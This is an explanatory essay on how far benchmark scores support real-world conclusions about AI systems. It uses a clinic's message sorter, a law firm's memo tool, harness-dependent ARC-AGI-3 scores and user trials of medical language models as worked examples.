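M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions and I for the conclusion. An evaluator states the conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, looks for evidence for and against each one, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish five kinds of inference:

| Inference | What the clinic would conclude | What has to hold |
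|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The sorter's miss rate on other messages from the same source is close to the observed rate | The test cases are independent of the model, properly sampled and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | The miss rate is similar at another clinic or on related tasks | Performance is stable across these settings, and the score is informative about other measures |
| Conceptualisation | The sorter is good at recognising urgent problems | The labelled task, the cases and the metric capture what "urgent" means |
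| Predictability | No sorter could do much better with the same messages | Evaluators tried varied models with enough data, and the messages contain the relevant facts |
| Decision | Nurses should read flagged messages first | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to each group and has no harmful wider effects |

ImageNet shows how conceptualisation can fail on a detail of scoring. Its organisers let a model make five guesses about each photograph and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched the label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would get full marks.

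Predictability matters most when every model does badly. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used a long-running survey of American families to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.19 for school grades and 0.23 for material hardship. Better data might have improved the predictions, since the survey had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, and later interviews turned up facts it had not recorded, such as one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor, not that such outcomes are impossible to predict.

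The clinic would face the same question if every sorter missed about 6% of Spanish messages. If the messages contain too little information, the clinic needs a system that can also read patients' records, but if the sorters were trained on too little Spanish, it needs a better sorter.

The clinic can decide to use the sorter without making the predictability inference, but it still has to make a judgement about costs, which a valid score can't supply. If nurses already read every message within ten minutes, even an excellent sorter isn't worth buying. A sorter that breaks the Spanish limit may still be useful if the clinic sends all Spanish messages straight to a nurse.

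### Flags that staff ignore or trust too much

Let m be the sorter's miss rate, a the share of flagged urgent messages that nurses deal with in time, and b the share of unflagged urgent messages that they still reach in time. The share of urgent messages that wait too long is

late = (1 − m)(1 − a) + m(1 − b)

Suppose nurses deal with 95% of flagged urgent messages in time and half of the unflagged ones. If the sorter misses 1.8% of urgent messages, 5.8% of urgent messages are dealt with late. Halving the miss rate would lower this only to 5.4%, but getting nurses to deal with 99% of the flagged messages in time would lower it to 1.9%. The clinic might gain more from changing the nurses' rota than from buying a better sorter.

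Nurses may also trust the sorter too much and stop looking through unflagged messages. If b then falls from 50% to 10%, the late share rises by 0.4 percentage points for English messages and 1.2 for Spanish ones. The rise is three times as large for Spanish messages because the sorter misses them three times as often.

Clinicians often don't fully follow a model's advice, even when it is good. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a language model that checked clinicians' notes at 16 Kenyan clinics and raised a red alert for anything it classified as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinicians'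 response justified in only 284.

The quantities in the formula also affect one another. A sorter tuned to miss less will usually raise more false alarms, and nurses who see many false alarms may respond to flags more slowly. The clinic therefore can't expect a reliable answer from combining m from the vendor's test with a from a study of another alert system.

### Sound steps that don't make a chain

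Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives this problem a general form. Let C₁ and C₂ be two inferences that someone wants to make one after the other, and let Warr mean that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its intended use. Then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Good evidence for each step isn't automatically good evidence for the conclusion reached by taking both.

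Part of the difficulty is a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. Every emerald anyone has examined is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word *grue* for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue if not. Before that date, every examined emerald is also grue, so the same observations fit the claim that all emeralds are grue. That claim implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue. Nobody believes this, but the observations alone don't justify preferring "green".

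Goodman held that we should prefer terms with a record of successful predictions. Reynolds asks only that evaluators state how they are extending a result, so that others can test the extension. If all the Spanish messages in the clinic's test came from Dominican patients, the result fits both "the sorter can handle Spanish" and "the sorter can handle Dominican Spanish". Testing the sorter on a few hundred messages from Mexican patients might help the clinic choose between these claims.

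Reynolds's main example is an imaginary law firm in Ontario. A developer reports that its model scored well on legal questions supplied with the documents needed to answer them. The firm is considering a product built on that model, which searches a legal database and drafts a memo for a lawyer to check line by line. Reynolds describes the evidence on each side by five features:

| | Developer's benchmark | Firm's own study |
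|---|---|---|
| Object | The model | The model, search software, prompts and lawyer's review |
| Population | New questions written to the same templates | Two kinds of request from the firm's files |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompts and scoring | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Correct answers | Defects left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

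Both concern "legal tasks", but they differ in every row.

The firm tests the product on 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should get. Before seeing any memos, two lawyers list the authorities each memo must cite. A memo is defective if it omits one of these, cites a source that can't be found, or cites a passage that doesn't support the claim. The firm will accept the product for a type of request if the 95% upper bound on the final defect rate is below 3% and no final memo cites a source that can't be found.

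In Reynolds's invented results, the lawyers' review reduces the defective termination memos from 38 to 1. The upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, below the 3% limit, so the product passes for those requests. The defective notice memos fall only from 52 to 18, two of which have citations that can't be traced to a source, so the product fails for notice requests. When the firm repeats the termination requests with irrelevant cases planted among the search results, two final memos are defective and the bound is 3.11%, so that test is inconclusive. The standard is demanding for a test of 200 requests, since a product with a true defect rate of 1% would meet it only about 40% of the time.

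None of these verdicts depends on the benchmark. Its score is the same for all 400 requests, so it can't explain why the product did well on one kind and badly on the other. The product's success on termination clauses doesn't confirm that the benchmark predicts legal work, either. Reynolds calls this *replacement*, because direct evidence from the firm makes the benchmark unnecessary for the decision. To test whether the benchmark predicts performance on this work, the firm would have to run several products with different benchmark scores on the same requests and see whether the higher-scoring ones produced fewer defects.

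Companies have skipped this kind of step. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false content) because the tools searched trusted databases. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A chain can fail even when the studies cover the same products and requests. Let B be a product's benchmark score, D whether its draft is defective and Z whether the final memo is. Then

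P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) · P(D = d | B), summed over the values of d

Studies of lawyers' reviews usually measure P(Z | D), how often a defect survives review, regardless of which product made it. Using that figure here assumes that the benchmark score adds no information about whether the lawyers will catch the defect.

Suppose a weak product makes 90 defective drafts, mostly with invented citations, and lawyers catch 88. A strong product makes 10, mostly by leaving out an important case, and lawyers catch 2. The overall catch rate is 90%, so we would expect one defective memo from the strong product and nine from the weak one. In fact, eight come from the strong product and two from the weak one, so the product with the better benchmark score and fewer defective drafts leads to more defective memos.

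Reynolds concedes that Kane's framework already allows for assumptions like these. Stating the principle separately is still useful in practice, because when a developer, a vendor and a hospital each run one study, nobody may be responsible for checking how the three studies fit together.

### One model with two scores

Even what an evaluation tested can be hard to identify, because a language model always runs inside other software. ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which ordinary people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports two sets of scores for the same model. The Standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses for every company's models, carries forward only what the model writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI to also preserve the model's hidden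 reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

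OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score obtained in the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still far ahead, but 37 points of the apparent gap came from switching software. The earlier model's performance had also depended heavily on its software. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described that model's gains from retaining reasoning and condensing conversations.

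Neither set of scores is wrong, and ARC Prize will report both. It says that the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. Someone choosing a product needs results from the software the product uses. If the clinic's vendor tested the sorter with each patient's earlier messages included, but the clinic's software sends only the latest one, the vendor's miss rate is for a different system from the one the clinic uses.

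### Good advice that people couldn't use

People can change the result even more than software does. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the Oxford trial of 1,298 people mentioned earlier. Each participant read a medical scenario, chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

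When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

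Much of the loss happened during the conversations and when participants chose among the models' suggestions. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

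Tests without human participants didn't predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions while fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

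The participants only imagined having symptoms, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say in a summary that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement, which is a broader claim than a trial of three old models can support. But the trial does show how large the gap between a model's knowledge and its usefulness can be.

### Judging a model by its effects on users

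Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, conclude from cases like these that evaluators should measure what happens to the people who use a system. They define its *utility* as

U = C_after − C_before

C is a list of measurements of how well a particular kind of user can achieve a particular goal in a stated setting at a stated time. Evaluators would identify the users and their goals, then choose the measurements, predict how the system might change people's behaviour, and follow the users over time. Mondal and Bhardwaj want separate results for each kind of user. In their invented example, a coding assistant helps senior engineers but leaves junior engineers less able than before.

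At the clinic, the natural measure is how long urgent messages wait. Waits could shorten after the sorter arrives simply because flu season has ended, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow the "before" figure to be either a user's earlier performance or their unassisted performance at the same time. The clinic should choose the second, and decide at random which nurses or shifts use the sorter. If the sorter cut the true share of late messages from 6% to 3%, a trial would need roughly 750 urgent messages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Collecting messages for both groups would take the clinic nearly four months, and the trial would need to run longer if results vary between nurses.

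Measuring effects on rare outcomes takes far larger trials. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the model. The model's advice improved the clinicians' notes, but the trial didn't establish that it reduced treatment failures. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

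Evaluators who measure effects still need a representative sample, which has to cover users, workplaces and periods as well as messages. The Kenyan result comes from one network of clinics over three months. The Oxford result comes from members of the public, and a trial with different users had a very different outcome. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model found the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. The trial had only 68 participants and used different cases, so the students' medical training may not fully explain the difference from the Oxford result. Evaluators couldn't have predicted either trial's result from the other, and they can't tell from either what the clinic's nurses will do.

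Mondal and Bhardwaj propose to save time with simulated users. Because a simulator may share the blind spots of the system it tests, they would use one only after checking it against data from real use. The Oxford results show why that check is necessary. But the check raises the original problem again, because a simulator that matches last year's nurses may not match those who join after a merger.

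Still, a trial at the clinic would include its own nurses, patients and software, so the clinic wouldn't have to combine separate studies of each to reach a conclusion. The proposal is most convincing for decisions like this one, about a particular system at a particular place. A developer that wants to claim its model helps clinics in general needs to test it at a sample of clinics, and may have a new model before the trial ends. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and published in February 2026.

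Benchmarks are much better suited to frequent comparisons. The clinic could run ten sorters on the same messages in an evening, repeat the test after every update, and know that a change of nurses didn't cause any difference in scores. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that benchmarks are valuable for tracking capabilities when little is at stake and for improving models quickly. For systems with serious consequences, they call a good benchmark result necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" may be too strong, because if a sound trial showed that patients were getting help sooner, a poor score on a general medical exam would be no reason to remove the sorter.

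A trial also exposes patients to the sorter's mistakes. The clinic should therefore use benchmark scores to shortlist sorters, then test them on its own past messages before any patient depends on them. It should also search deliberately for dangerous misses, which a four-month trial would probably be too small to reveal. Only a sorter that does well on these tests should go into a trial with nurses.
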